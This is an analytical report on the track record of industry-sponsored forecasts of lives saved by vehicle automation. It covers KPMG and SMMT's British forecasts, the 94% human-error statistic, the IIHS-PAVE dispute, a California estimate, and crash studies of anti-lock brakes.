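# The track record of industry-sponsored forecasts of automation safety benefits

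## What a safety-benefit forecast contains and how it is checked

A safety-benefit forecast is a prediction of how many deaths, injuries or errors a technology will prevent. Makers of cars, aircraft, hospital software and warehouse robots have published such forecasts for decades, as have their trade associations and the consultants they hire. An industry-sponsored forecast is one that a firm or trade body made or paid for while it had a financial interest in the technology or in a rule that would require it. That interest can favor a high estimate, as when a company sells automatic brakes, or a low one, as when a company would rather not fit them.

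Hautzinger, Pfeiffer and Simon (2012), in *Evaluation Tools*, a handbook for a European road-safety project, note that many vehicle safety systems need more than a decade to spread widely enough for accident statistics to show their effect. Investors, regulators and the public have to decide long before then, so a forecast may be the only number they have. Developers of AI systems now make similar promises. How far to believe them depends partly on how the older promises turned out, and judging that requires care about what counts as a forecast coming true.

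### Forecasts, goals, potential and performance

A dated forecast gives a quantity, a place and a period. Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies*, estimated that driver assistance (systems that warn, brake or steer while a human driver remains responsible) would prevent about 37 million crashes, 14 million injuries and 249,000 deaths in the United States from 2021 through 2050. Later evidence can prove that estimate wrong, but a carmaker that misses its goal or "vision" of no deaths in its new cars by a certain year has not made a false prediction.

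A claim of potential is harder to test. Benson, Tefft and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Reduction in Crashes, Injuries and Deaths*, counted crashes that "theoretically might have been prevented" if the vehicles involved had carried driver assistance. Continued deaths do not contradict this claim, because it includes no date and no prediction that anyone will buy the equipment. To refute it, a critic has to show that the crashes were of the wrong type or that the system fails in them. Claims about present performance are easier to test if the data are open. For example, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the finding that Waymo's driverless cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles.

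People blur the distinction between these statements when they repeat them. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive wrote that driver assistance "will prevent" the 37 million crashes, while the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Your auto's safety net* used "could prevent" for the same estimate. Naumann and colleagues use both wordings and also give a range, from just over 150,000 lives saved if uptake and use are low to nearly 300,000 if they are high. The difference between "will" and "could" matters once the results come in, because a sponsor can then retreat from one to the other.

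An estimate can include a date without being a forecast. In *Prospective Effectiveness Assessment of ADAS and Active Safety Systems via Virtual Simulation*, Alvarez, Page and colleagues reviewed how a group of mostly European carmakers, suppliers and research institutes estimate benefits. They recommend that a research question specify the effect, the function, the situations and the time horizon, and sometimes the share of vehicles equipped. One of their model questions is how far automatic braking for pedestrians would reduce urban pedestrian crashes in Germany two years ahead, with the system in 100% of passenger vehicles. No country replaces all its passenger vehicles in two years, so the answer would describe the system's potential rather than forecast its actual benefit.

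### The arithmetic of a benefit

Most forecasts, however elaborate, come down to one multiplication:

benefit = target population × effectiveness × adoption × share of the time the system is in use and working

The target population is the set of accidents or errors that the technology could in principle affect. Its size depends on what the analyst includes. Naumann and colleagues left out crashes in which one car drives into the side of another at a junction or turns across its path, because current systems often fail there. Those crashes account for nearly 40% of deaths in two-vehicle collisions, so including them would have made the target population far larger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, devoted a whole report to this count, *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles* (Wang, 2019).

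Effectiveness is the share of the target population that the technology prevents when a vehicle, hospital or workplace has it. Naumann and colleagues set an effectiveness for each type of crash, then reduced it for hazards such as darkness or rain. When a crash involved both, they applied only the larger reduction, because both restrict a camera's view and multiplying the two reductions would have counted some of the loss twice.

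When few vehicles have a safety feature, it can deliver almost no benefit for years, even if its potential is large. According to insurance-industry figures quoted by Carnegie Mellon University (2021), about 2% of registered US vehicles had forward collision warning in 2018, and the university's researchers estimated that warning systems prevented about 40 deaths that year. Owners also turn features off. *Evaluating and Rating the Safety Benefits of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Mehler, Gershon and Reimer, 2023) cites a survey of cars brought to dealers for service, in which 49% had their lane-keeping features turned off. For lane departure warnings alone, the share ranged from 40% to 67%, depending on the brand.

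Small errors in a forecast's inputs compound when the inputs are multiplied. Suppose a manufacturer forecasts the benefit of a new device by multiplying four inputs, each of which turns out to be a fifth too high. The forecast would be slightly more than double the correct figure.

| Factor | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Target population (deaths a year) | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Effectiveness | 48% | 40% |
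| Adoption | 60% | 50% |
| Share of time in use and working | 60% | 50% |
| Deaths prevented a year | 2,074 | 1,000 |

None of the forecast figures would look unreasonable on its own, yet the forecast total is more than double the actual total. Underestimates compound too. If all four inputs had been a fifth too low, the forecast would have been 410. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, making a forecast right by luck.

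The calculation can go wrong in two other ways. First, multiplying averages assumes that the factors are unrelated. If the drivers who crash most own the oldest cars, a device may be installed in half of all cars but present in far fewer than half of the crashes. Second, the reductions from devices aimed at the same accidents can't simply be added. Hautzinger and colleagues give the example of two measures that reduce accidents by 20% and 30%. Together they leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the accidents, a reduction of 44%, not 50%. Adding two vendors' forecasts can therefore overstate the combined benefit, even if each forecast is accurate for its own product.

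### Estimates before and after use

A prospective estimate is made before a system is in wide use, so it has to draw on models, tests or expert judgement. Alvarez and colleagues describe the usual simulation procedure. Analysts search crash databases for situations that the system might affect and reconstruct them without the system. They then rerun the events with a simulated version of it and compare the results. If the simulated car still hits something, but more slowly, they use a curve that relates speed change to injury to estimate how much the chance of injury falls. The curve depends on the sample of casualties used to build it. Some teams generate artificial traffic instead of replaying recorded crashes, and others skip simulation and ask experts for a rough figure. More careful models also rely on judgement. Naumann and colleagues often found no published effectiveness figure for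 a specific crash type, so they used their own best estimates for 2017 and 2050.

A retrospective evaluation uses records from after the technology has gone into service. The simplest design compares accident rates in vehicles with and without the device. If the equipped cars also have other safety equipment, the analyst may be unable to tell which system caused the difference. Hautzinger and colleagues describe a design, called induced exposure, that needs data only on vehicles that have crashed. For stability control, which helps a driver control a skidding car, the analyst sorts crashes into those with skidding and those without. If the device works, skidding crashes should make up a smaller share of all crashes among equipped cars than among unequipped ones.

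In 2012, Mehler and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began comparing predicted and observed safety benefits for a rating scheme. Observed benefits were often lower than theory, simulation or pre-production tests had suggested, which surprised some of the experts and industry representatives they consulted. The possible reasons they list include roads and weather that vary more than on the test track, production versions that differ from prototypes, and drivers who misunderstand the system or never turn it on. They also list behavioural adaptation, in which people who feel protected may drive faster or use their phones and so offset part of the benefit.

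Retrospective figures can also be too low. If half the owners have switched a device off, comparing cars with and without it measures its effect as people use it. This is the right measure for scoring a forecast of lives saved, but it understates how effective the device is when switched on. Early data may also come from a version that the maker has since improved.

### Baselines and exposure

A safety benefit is the difference between what happens with a technology and what would have happened without it. Forecasters have to construct the second scenario, called the baseline, because no one can observe it. In their baseline, Naumann and colleagues held driver assistance at its 2017–2019 level and let total vehicle travel grow by 1% a year, which compounds to about 37% by 2050. They expect the technology to prevent a quarter of the crashes that would otherwise occur that year. If crashes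 rise in step with travel, the United States would have about 103 crashes in 2050 (three quarters of 137) for every 100 in 2018, even if the forecast were exactly right.

For this reason, a rise or fall in total deaths does not show whether a forecast was right. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the US rate of fatal crashes has stayed at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014 although cars have become safer, and concludes that current methods can do little more to improve safety. The flat rate does not support that conclusion, because better brakes may have saved many lives while faster or more distracted driving caused as many deaths. NHTSA's study of vehicle safety technologies from 1960 to 2012 takes a sounder approach. It uses a statistical model to estimate the lives those technologies saved, and reports recorded deaths separately.

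Totals can also overstate a safety benefit. Hautzinger and colleagues warn about test sites that planners choose because of their many accidents. A bad year is partly due to chance, so the next year will probably be better whatever anyone installs. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It would also make robots look more effective than they are if a warehouse brought them in after an unusually bad year for injuries.

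Comparisons also need exposure, the amount of use over which events occur. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports more than 2,400 US crashes of vehicles with driver assistance between July 2021 and November 2023, and nearly 340 of fully automated vehicles. These counts cannot show which type was safer without the miles each type drove. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports as surveillance and exposure-adjusted studies as stronger comparative evidence. However, the mileage usually comes from the operator, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that studies of crash rates can cover only the companies that publish it.

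Even when mileage is known, the figures for driverless cars and human drivers may count different things. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for studies of driverless cars, notes that US operators had to report any crash with property damage or injury, whereas fewer than half of such crashes among human drivers are reported to the police. Comparing the two directly therefore makes driverless cars look worse. Mixing units can have the same effect. Two cars that collide count as one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the national rate of crashed vehicles per mile is 1.8 times the rate of crashes per mile. Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with a human crash rate therefore makes the human figure far too low. The checklist also urges caution in drawing conclusions about fatal crashes from minor ones, since their causes often differ.

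### The realisation ratio

The realisation ratio is the realised outcome divided by the forecast. A value of 1 means the forecast was exact, 0.5 means half the forecast benefit occurred, and a value above 1 means the forecast was too low. The hypothetical device above has a ratio of 1,000 ÷ 2,074, or 0.48. A close precedent is the "gross savings realization rate" that NREL, a US government energy laboratory, defines for energy-saving programmes. It relates the savings an evaluator finds to the savings claimed.

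A single ratio shows how large a forecast's error was but not what caused it. In *Uncertainty in Site Inspection and Tracking Database Estimates of Savings*, Sonnenblick and Eto studied three programmes that subsidised efficient lighting in commercial buildings. They compared estimates with results separately for hours of operation, watts saved per item and items installed per site. A safety forecast can be broken down in the same way. Readers who want to discount the next claim need to know which input was wrong. If a device works as promised but sells slowly, for example, the error reflects more on the sales department's judgement than on the engineers'.

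A realisation ratio is only as good as the match between the forecast and the result it compares. According to Mehler and colleagues, NHTSA estimated that fitting rear-view cameras to all vehicles could cut deaths in reversing crashes by 46%. Early insurance data for one brand then showed 22.2% fewer high-severity injury claims but 3.1% more collision claims, and data for another brand showed no significant effect. Dividing 22.2 by 46 gives about half, but this is not a realisation ratio, because the estimate concerned deaths across a national fleet and the result concerned injury claims for one make of car.

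### Who pays and who checks

That estimate came from a regulator, so companies are not alone in being over-optimistic. But the sponsors considered here are manufacturers, their trade bodies and the consultants they hire. A consultant's report can look independent, so it matters who commissioned it and who chose the assumptions.

Industry forecasts are usually compared with work by regulators, insurers and academics, all of whom have interests too. An agency that has imposed a rule has an interest in finding that it was worth its cost. NHTSA, for example, sponsored and published Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), which assesses the costs and benefits of the agency's own standards from 1968 to 2019. Insurers pay for crashes, so they save money when other people buy equipment that prevents them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the charity that produced the figure of 37 million crashes,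 gets part of its funding from insurance companies affiliated with the American Automobile Association's motor clubs.

Academic work is often less separate from industry than it appears. In 2023, the members of the research consortium that grew out of the MIT rating project included Toyota, BMW, Honda and Volvo, as well as insurers and consumer groups. Employees of Waymo and of Cruise, then another driverless-car company, wrote the RAVE checklist with researchers from universities and an insurance-funded institute. The checklist nonetheless advises analysts to test other assumptions where the data leave doubt, or to choose the one that makes the driverless car look less safe.

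## Modelled projections of lives saved by driverless cars

Forecasters began predicting how many lives driverless cars would save well before anyone could buy or hire one. They had no crash records to work from, so they multiplied the share of accidents they assumed were preventable by an assumed rate of adoption. This method can be checked unusually directly in Britain, where the car industry's trade body, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), published three forecasts between 2015 and 2023. The first included an adoption figure for every year to 2030.

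### The 2015 forecast

SMMT commissioned the consultancy KPMG to write *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), which SMMT's chief executive, Mike Hawes, called "an independent study". KPMG forecast that connected cars (which exchange data with networks and with each other) and autonomous cars would together save more than 2,500 lives and prevent more than 25,000 serious accidents in the United Kingdom between 2014 and 2030. KPMG interviewed academics and carmakers' senior managers, and drew on estimates of adoption by the research firm IHS. It then compared a Britain in which vehicle connectivity stayed the same with one in which the technology spread at the rate KPMG projected.

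KPMG expected the technology to be worth £51 billion a year by 2030, but only £2 billion of that came from safety, compared with £20 billion from people making better use of their time in connected cars. In two sentences of an appendix, KPMG assumed that 94% of accidents are due to human error and that this would halve by 2030. It did not explain why it chose a half.

Taken literally, the assumption means that technology would prevent 47% of all accidents in 2030. Great Britain had 1,713 road deaths in 2013, according to the Department for Transport's *Facts on Road Fatalities* (2015). If deaths fell in line with accidents, about 800 lives would be saved in 2030 alone, almost a third of the 2,500 forecast for the whole period. An even spread would be about 150 a year. Most of the forecast benefit must therefore fall in the late 2020s, so it would be unfair to expect a proportionate share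 of it by 2025. The adoption figures can fairly be checked by then, because KPMG gave them year by year.

### Levels of automation and the adoption table

KPMG used the levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
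| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions, such as on a motorway | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions with no human backup | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, while a driverless car is at Level 4 or 5. At Level 3, which falls between them, the person may look away but must be ready to drive.

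KPMG expected 4% of the cars built in Britain in 2017 to have Level 3 technology. The share would rise to 16% in 2021, 48% in 2023 and 81% in 2025. Levels 4 and 5 would start at 4% of production in 2025 and reach 25% in 2030.

In 2025 the hands-free motorway systems on sale in Britain, such as Ford's BlueCruise, were still Level 2, so drivers had to keep watching the road. Parliament had passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but KPMG's *Unlocking the UK CAM Opportunity* (2024) described it as a framework that still needed secondary legislation. The government then planned pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027. KPMG's table counts cars built in Britain with the technology on board, many of them for export, so it isn't strictly a forecast of what British drivers could use. Even allowing for that, its figure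 of 81% was far too high, and the realisation ratio for adoption in 2025 is close to zero.

KPMG had some official grounds for optimism about the law. A month earlier, the government had promised in the Department for Transport's *The Pathway to Driverless Cars* (2015) to amend domestic regulations by summer 2017, though the main statute came seven years late.

The choice of Level 3 was also a problem. *Automated Driving Systems*, a study by the British research organisation TRL (Robinson, Wallbank and Baig, 2017), reported that Google had already decided to skip Level 3 and that an expert at Ford wanted to go straight to Level 4. Both companies saw the handover from car to person as the difficult part. The carmakers KPMG interviewed two years earlier had all regarded Level 3 as a stepping stone.

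The speed of KPMG's curve had precedent. Robinson and colleagues estimate that new features have traditionally taken about ten years from first sale to become available on 95% of new cars. KPMG's combined figures for Levels 3 to 5 follow the same timeline, rising from 4% in 2017 to 95% in 2027. However, the ten-year pattern came from successful features, and KPMG applied it to technology that did not yet exist.

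The halving of accidents would have been implausible even if the adoption table had been correct. KPMG noted that Britons buy about 2.4 million cars a year and have more than 30 million on the road. If British sales had matched the production table, Britons would have bought about 1.7 million Level 4 or 5 cars by the end of 2030, or roughly 6% of the fleet. Level 3 cars would have made up a little over half, but they drive themselves only in limited conditions. Most of the fall in accidents would have had to come from those cars and from simpler aids such as automatic braking.

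### Where the 94% comes from

KPMG attributed its 94% figure to the Department for Transport, but the department's *The Pathway to Driverless Cars* says that human error is a factor in "over 90%" of collisions and gives no source. The exact figure appears in *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a two-page factsheet that NHTSA, the US regulator, issued in the same month as the department's report. KPMG may have taken the number from the factsheet or from a British table. People now quote and dispute the factsheet's version.

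Investigators for NHTSA visited the scenes of 5,470 US crashes between 2005 and 2007, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events before the collision. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and recorded the rest as unknown. In its factsheet on these results, NHTSA warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of a crash or an assignment of fault. The investigators inspected only the outside of vehicles, so they could easily have missed internal faults.

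Suppose a driver glances at a phone and brakes too late for a queue of traffic past a blind bend. An investigator would probably record a recognition error by the driver, the largest category in the survey. A lower speed limit or a warning sign might also have prevented the crash, but the form allows only one critical reason. People who quote the 94% figure often miss this limitation. One Maine resident told state legislators that drivers "caused" 94% of accidents, and argued from this that vehicle inspections do not improve safety.

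Similar percentages circulated decades earlier. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, traced them to a 1979 US study, which found that human error was a definite or probable cause of 90–93% of crashes, and a British study published in 1980, which gave a figure of 95%. The British figure included mistakes by pedestrians, which a car's software cannot correct but may be able to react to. These percentages depend heavily on definitions. In British police data for 2014, reported by ITS International, officers cited driver or rider error or reaction in 74% of accidents, and they could list up to six factors for each.

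Automation may be able to prevent a crash that had several causes. If a crash needed both a bad junction and an inattentive driver, an attentive machine would have prevented it, so critics of the 94% figure sometimes draw too much from NHTSA's warning. The stronger objection is that the investigators recorded how people failed and had no information on how often a machine would fail in the same places. Automation could prevent 94% of crashes only if the machine never made errors of its own and all of those crashes would have been avoided without the driver's last mistake. The survey also covers only crashes, so it omits every occasion on which a human driver avoided one. Smith thought the human-error figure was a good starting point for a discussion of automation but should not be its conclusion.

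### Estimates of the preventable share

In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, used the same survey to examine which driver errors a machine would avoid. They reviewed the files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the drivers' contributions into five kinds: errors in perceiving, in predicting, in deciding and in carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation by drink, illness or sleep. They then assumed that every vehicle on the road drove itself and had perfect sensors.

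Such vehicles would see better than people and would never be drunk or asleep. Crashes due only to errors of perception made up 23% of the sample and crashes involving incapacity another 10%, together the "third" that newspapers reported. In the remaining crashes, a driver had misjudged someone else's movements, chosen to speed or botched an evasive manoeuvre, or the crash was unavoidable, for example because an axle broke. The researchers argued that a self-driving car could make these driver errors too. Their example was the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The system had trouble identifying her, and even after it did, it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

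IIHS said that automation might prevent only a third of crashes if the vehicles "drive too much like people", and that designers could prevent more by putting safety ahead of speed and convenience.

The industry coalition Partners for Autonomous Vehicle Education (PAVE, 2020) replied the same day that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. Speeding and other violations contributed to 38% of the crashes in the study. Adding those to the original 34% gives 72%, which PAVE considered far closer to the technology's potential. Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) summarises a longer reply, in which the coalition said that no developer had even hinted at letting passengers trade safety for speed.

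PAVE was right that the figure of a third assumes badly designed cars, although IIHS had said much the same. Waymo also reports about 80% fewer injury crashes for its driverless cars in a few US cities, which is closer to PAVE's 72% than to a third. However, PAVE wrongly described the study as an estimate of road deaths, when the researchers had counted crashes serious enough for a tow truck and an ambulance call. Its 72% also assumes flawless sensors and no human drivers on the road. In its statement, PAVE conceded of automation that "we can only guess at its ultimate impact".

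Both estimates leave out adoption. Robinson and colleagues included it in their British study, written for the Transport Research Foundation rather than a carmaker. They took 50 crashes from a database of detailed investigations and asked how each would have ended if one of the cars had been at Level 4. They judged that 11 (22%) would not have happened and could not determine the outcome of another 10. For adoption, they assumed that automated cars would go on sale in 2020 and spread as electric and hybrid cars had since 2005, reaching 8–19% of the British fleet by 2040.

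Multiplying the two gives a reduction of roughly 2–4% in fatal and serious collisions in 2040, or between 100 and 650 collisions a year. KPMG's assumption implied a 47% reduction in all accidents in 2030. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Robinson and colleagues left out collisions of three or more vehicles and did not count the benefit of crashes becoming less severe. They called their uptake figures conservative and their method a proof of concept. The 22% is based on only 50 cases, so it could easily be well off. Even this cautious forecast was optimistic about timing, since it assumed sales from 2020, which was too early.

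### British road deaths since the forecast

Great Britain had 1,538 road deaths in 2025, according to the government's final statistics (TRL, 2026). Highways Magazine reported that this was the lowest number on record outside the pandemic years. It was 175 fewer than in 2013, the last full year before KPMG's projection period began.

The 175 fewer deaths a year had little to do with cars at Level 3 or above, because there were almost none. The drop is slightly larger than the average of 150 lives saved a year implied by the total in KPMG's 2015 forecast, but this is a coincidence, and the comparison assumes that deaths would otherwise have stayed at 1,713.

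Road deaths in Britain had been falling before then, from 6,352 in 1979 to 1,754 in 2012, or nearly 4% a year. If that trend had continued from 2013, there would have been about 1,070 deaths in 2025. Against this baseline, there were about 470 more deaths than expected, rather than 175 fewer. Neither baseline is obviously right. The earlier decline came partly from one-time changes, such as getting most people to wear seat belts, and traffic, policing and the pandemic all affected the later years.

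Deaths fell in 2025, but the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 451 from the year before, to 29,918, according to Highways Magazine.

KPMG's forecast of 2,500 lives saved can't be properly assessed until after 2030, and the result will depend on what counts as an autonomous or connected car. Automatic braking was already on sale in 2015 and has since become common. If it has saved lives, an evaluator must decide whether to count them towards the forecast, since the technology would have spread without driverless cars.

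### SMMT's forecasts of 2019 and 2023

For SMMT's second forecast, *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated that the technology would save 3,900 lives from 2019 to 2030. This total explicitly included lives saved by driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection. SMMT's third forecast, published in 2023 and again based on work by KPMG, also gave 3,900 lives but extended the period to 2040.

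| Published | Period | Lives saved | Average per year | Serious accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2014–2030 | 2,500 | 147 | 25,000 |
| 2019 | 2019–2030 | 3,900 | 325 | 47,000 |
| 2023 | 2023–2040 | 3,900 | 217 | 60,000 |

Consultants' expectations of automation fell sharply between 2015 and 2019. In 2015 KPMG expected Level 3 cars to make up 81% of British production in 2025, whereas in 2019 Frost & Sullivan expected 12% of new registrations to be Level 3 and 6% Level 4. Yet the forecast number of lives saved each year more than doubled. Driver assistance probably explains much of this increase, because 73.5% of new cars had automatic braking by 2018, according to an SMMT press release. The 2019 forecast may therefore prove more accurate than the 2015 one, though largely because of automatic braking that the industry was already selling.

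One of Frost & Sullivan's totals is hard to reconcile with the rest. The consultants wrote that the technology could eliminate "almost 56,000 crashes of all kinds" by 2030, alongside their estimates that it could prevent 47,000 serious collisions and 3,900 deaths. That leaves at most 9,000 minor crashes. It would be very strange for the technology to prevent five serious crashes for every minor one, since people with slight injuries outnumbered those killed or seriously injured by more than three to one in 2025. The 56,000 may refer to a different period, but if so the consultants didn't say which.

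The 2019 forecast's 12% figure for Level 3 also assumed that Britain would amend its traffic laws by 2022. Its economic estimates assumed about £10 billion of net government spending on infrastructure and a favourable agreement on leaving the European Union. SMMT was asking the government for several of these. A sponsor whose forecast depends on policies it is lobbying for can blame any shortfall on ministers. Here ministers would deserve some of the blame, since they had set 2021 as the year for driverless cars on British roads.

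The 2023 forecast was only partly an industry product, since a public agency, Innovate UK, paid for it. It covered buses, lorries and farm vehicles as well as cars. The share of accidents attributed to human error had fallen to "up to 88%", as quoted in RoadSafe's *British self-driving tech could save lives, cut insurance premiums and reduce congestion*. When SMMT announced the results, it admitted that fully automated journeys were "still some way off" and called for new legislation before the next election. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act the following year. The projected total of 3,900 lives saved was the same as in 2019, but the average saving per year had dropped by a third.

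### From 25,000 accidents to 25,000 lives

Many more people read the publicity for a forecast than the forecast itself, and in 2015 some of SMMT's publicity overstated KPMG's estimate. KPMG forecast that a total of 25,000 serious accidents would be prevented from 2014 to 2030. On the day of publication, SMMT's *Connected cars to deliver huge UK jobs boost, finds first UK study* (2015) reported this as a reduction of "more than 25,000 a year by 2030". SMMT's download page for the report gave the number without "a year".

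In the trade press, The Engineer (2015) repeated the annual figure from the press release, as did BusinessCar's *A quarter of new cars launched by 2030* (2015), which also dropped the word "serious". The London newspaper City AM's *Driverless cars could create 320,000 UK jobs and save 25,000 lives* reported the number of accidents prevented as the number of lives saved, which was ten times KPMG's figure for lives saved. Some coverage, such as IBTimes UK's *Connected autonomous car industry will create 320,000 UK jobs*, correctly gave the accident figure as a total rather than an annual number.

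Comparing the figures with British road casualty totals would have exposed both errors. At the 2013 rate, 25,000 deaths is more than fourteen years of British road deaths. Preventing 25,000 serious accidents a year is also implausible, because fewer than 30,000 people a year are killed or seriously injured in Britain, and KPMG expected only a minority of cars to have the technology for most of the period.

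*Could driverless vehicles prevent up to 95% of all traffic accidents* (2016), a University of Southampton news page, summarises a report in favour of driverless cars that the Institution of Mechanical Engineers published that year. The Institution argued that the technology could save up to £51 billion a year, with fewer accidents first among the reasons. KPMG had attributed £2 billion of the same sum to safety. The 95% in the headline was again the share of accidents attributed to human error. City Monitor criticised a similar headline because its writer had assumed that removing drivers would prevent every accident in which a driver had erred.

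Groups that don't sell cars have made similar mistakes. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, correctly explained NHTSA's warning about the 94% figure in *Automation could reduce collisions by 22% by 2040 say UK researchers* (2019), but the headline is wrong. The 22% was the share of sampled crashes that a Level 4 car would have avoided, and the expected fall in collisions by 2040 was 2–4%. ETSC also contrasted the 22% with an 80% reduction that it attributed to a 2015 KPMG report. The 80% figure is not in KPMG's report for SMMT. Robinson and colleagues, who also cite it, connect it with a prediction about car insurance.

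### The California estimate of 2024

In the United States, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, used a similar calculation against a bill that would have let California's cities ban driverless cars. Its senior economist, Harger, in *AVs in California Could Have Saved Up to 1,300 Lives*, looked back at 2020–2022 and asked how many people would have survived if automated vehicles had replaced some human drivers. The calculation has three inputs, and the results imply that the first, the number of deaths over the three years, was about 12,150:

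12,150 deaths × 13% adoption × 85% effectiveness ≈ 1,342 lives

The adoption figure came from the consultancy Steer, which considered three scenarios for the share of US cars that would be automated. Harger's headline figure is based on the most optimistic. The estimate falls to 331 lives saved with Steer's moderate share of 3.2%, and to 135 with its conservative share of 1.3%. The headline figure is thus ten times the conservative estimate, entirely because it assumes more automated vehicles on the road. All three figures estimate how many lives could have been saved in a period that was already over, so later evidence about adoption cannot prove them wrong.

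The 85% is a weaker basis than it looks, because Harger applied a finding about injuries to deaths. Waymo had found that its cars were 6.8 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash with an injury, over about 7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. At the US average rate, human drivers would have had about a tenth of one fatal crash over that distance, so a record of no deaths can't show whether a fleet is less likely than they are to have fatal crashes. Harger also found no deaths in the accident reports that companies testing automated vehicles had filed in California for 2020–2022, which is equally uninformative without a far larger mileage.

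Fatal crashes involve high speed, alcohol or unworn seat belts more often than the injury crashes that make up most of Waymo's comparison. An automated car might prevent a larger share of fatal crashes than of injury crashes because it avoids drunk driving and speeding, or a smaller share if many fatal crashes happen on fast rural roads where Waymo's cars had hardly driven. Harger's calculation doesn't account for either possibility. It also assumes that the cars replaced would have crashed as often as the average car, but a city-centre taxi service may carry few people who would otherwise have driven home drunk from a country bar.

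Publicity for the estimate again changed its wording. Harger wrote in the title that the vehicles "could" have saved "up to" 1,300 lives. Goldin (2024) changed "could" to "would" in the headline, *Autonomous Vehicles Would Have Saved Lives in California and New York*, and gave the figure in the text as 1,300 without "up to". He included the conservative scenario but put the saving at 100 lives instead of 135, an error that did not favour the sponsor. He also reported Harger's companion study for New York, in which the main estimate was 500 lives saved over 2018–2022 and the conservative estimate was just over 50, again a roughly tenfold gap.

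## Crash statistics for anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic braking

Driverless cars are still too rare to appear in national crash statistics, but simpler devices have been in ordinary cars for decades. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) release and reapply the brakes many times a second so that the wheels keep turning during an emergency stop. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide off the path the driver is steering. Automatic emergency braking slows or stops the car when its sensors detect an obstacle ahead. ABS fell short of what almost all its supporters expected, while the other two have performed roughly as expected, at least in the kinds of crash they suit best.

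### Finding a device's effect in crash records

Cars with and without a new safety device usually differ in other ways too. Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners and received about 21,000 replies. Drivers of cars with ABS reported about 10% fewer accidents than other drivers. But their cars tended to have larger engines and cover more miles, and the drivers were more often middle-aged men. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap to 3%, with a 90% confidence interval from 12% fewer accidents to 7% more.

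Analysts who have only crash records use a method called induced exposure, in which the control group is crashes that the device should not affect. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a study for the US regulator NHTSA, describes how the agency first applied this method to ABS in cars. The agency studied fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 in which a car ran off the road and rolled over or hit a fixed object. Its control group was collisions between vehicles on dry roads, where ABS seemed to make little difference.

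| Cars | Ran off the road | Control crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two model years without ABS | 431 | 1,021 | 0.422 |
| First two model years with ABS | 463 | 858 | 0.540 |

Cars with ABS had 7% more run-off-road crashes than cars without it. They also had 16% fewer control crashes, which suggests that these newer cars had spent less time on the road. The ratio of run-off-road crashes to control crashes was 0.540 with ABS and 0.422 without it, so ABS was associated with a 28% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes for the same exposure.

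This calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the model years. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* shows how much other differences can matter. Evans, a General Motors researcher, studied seven of the company's models that lacked ABS in 1991 and had it as standard in 1992. In Texas, the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 26% lower for the 1992 cars. But those cars were also a year newer, and many were still unsold in early 1992, so they missed some of that winter's weather. Evans therefore calculated the same ratio for all other cars of the two model years, and it was also 10% lower for the 1992 cars. Dividing the first result by the second (0.741 ÷ 0.902 = 0.822) left an 18% reduction for ABS.

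The control crashes must also be ones that the device doesn't affect. Evans estimated that on wet roads ABS made a car 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, presumably because it stopped sooner than the following driver expected. Kahane and Dang's control group for fatal crashes includes moving cars hit from behind. If Evans is right, ABS added some crashes to the control group, which makes ABS look slightly better in their study than it is.

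### Anti-lock brakes on the test track and in advertising

NHTSA tested ABS at a track in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. Kahane and Dang report that the vehicle never began to spin in 494 straight-line emergency stops with four-wheel ABS switched on, on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel. With ABS switched off, vehicles turned at least slightly sideways in 72 of 88 stops on a wet, slippery road sealant. ABS shortened stopping distances by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet roads, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel, because locked wheels push up a bank of stones that helps to slow the car.

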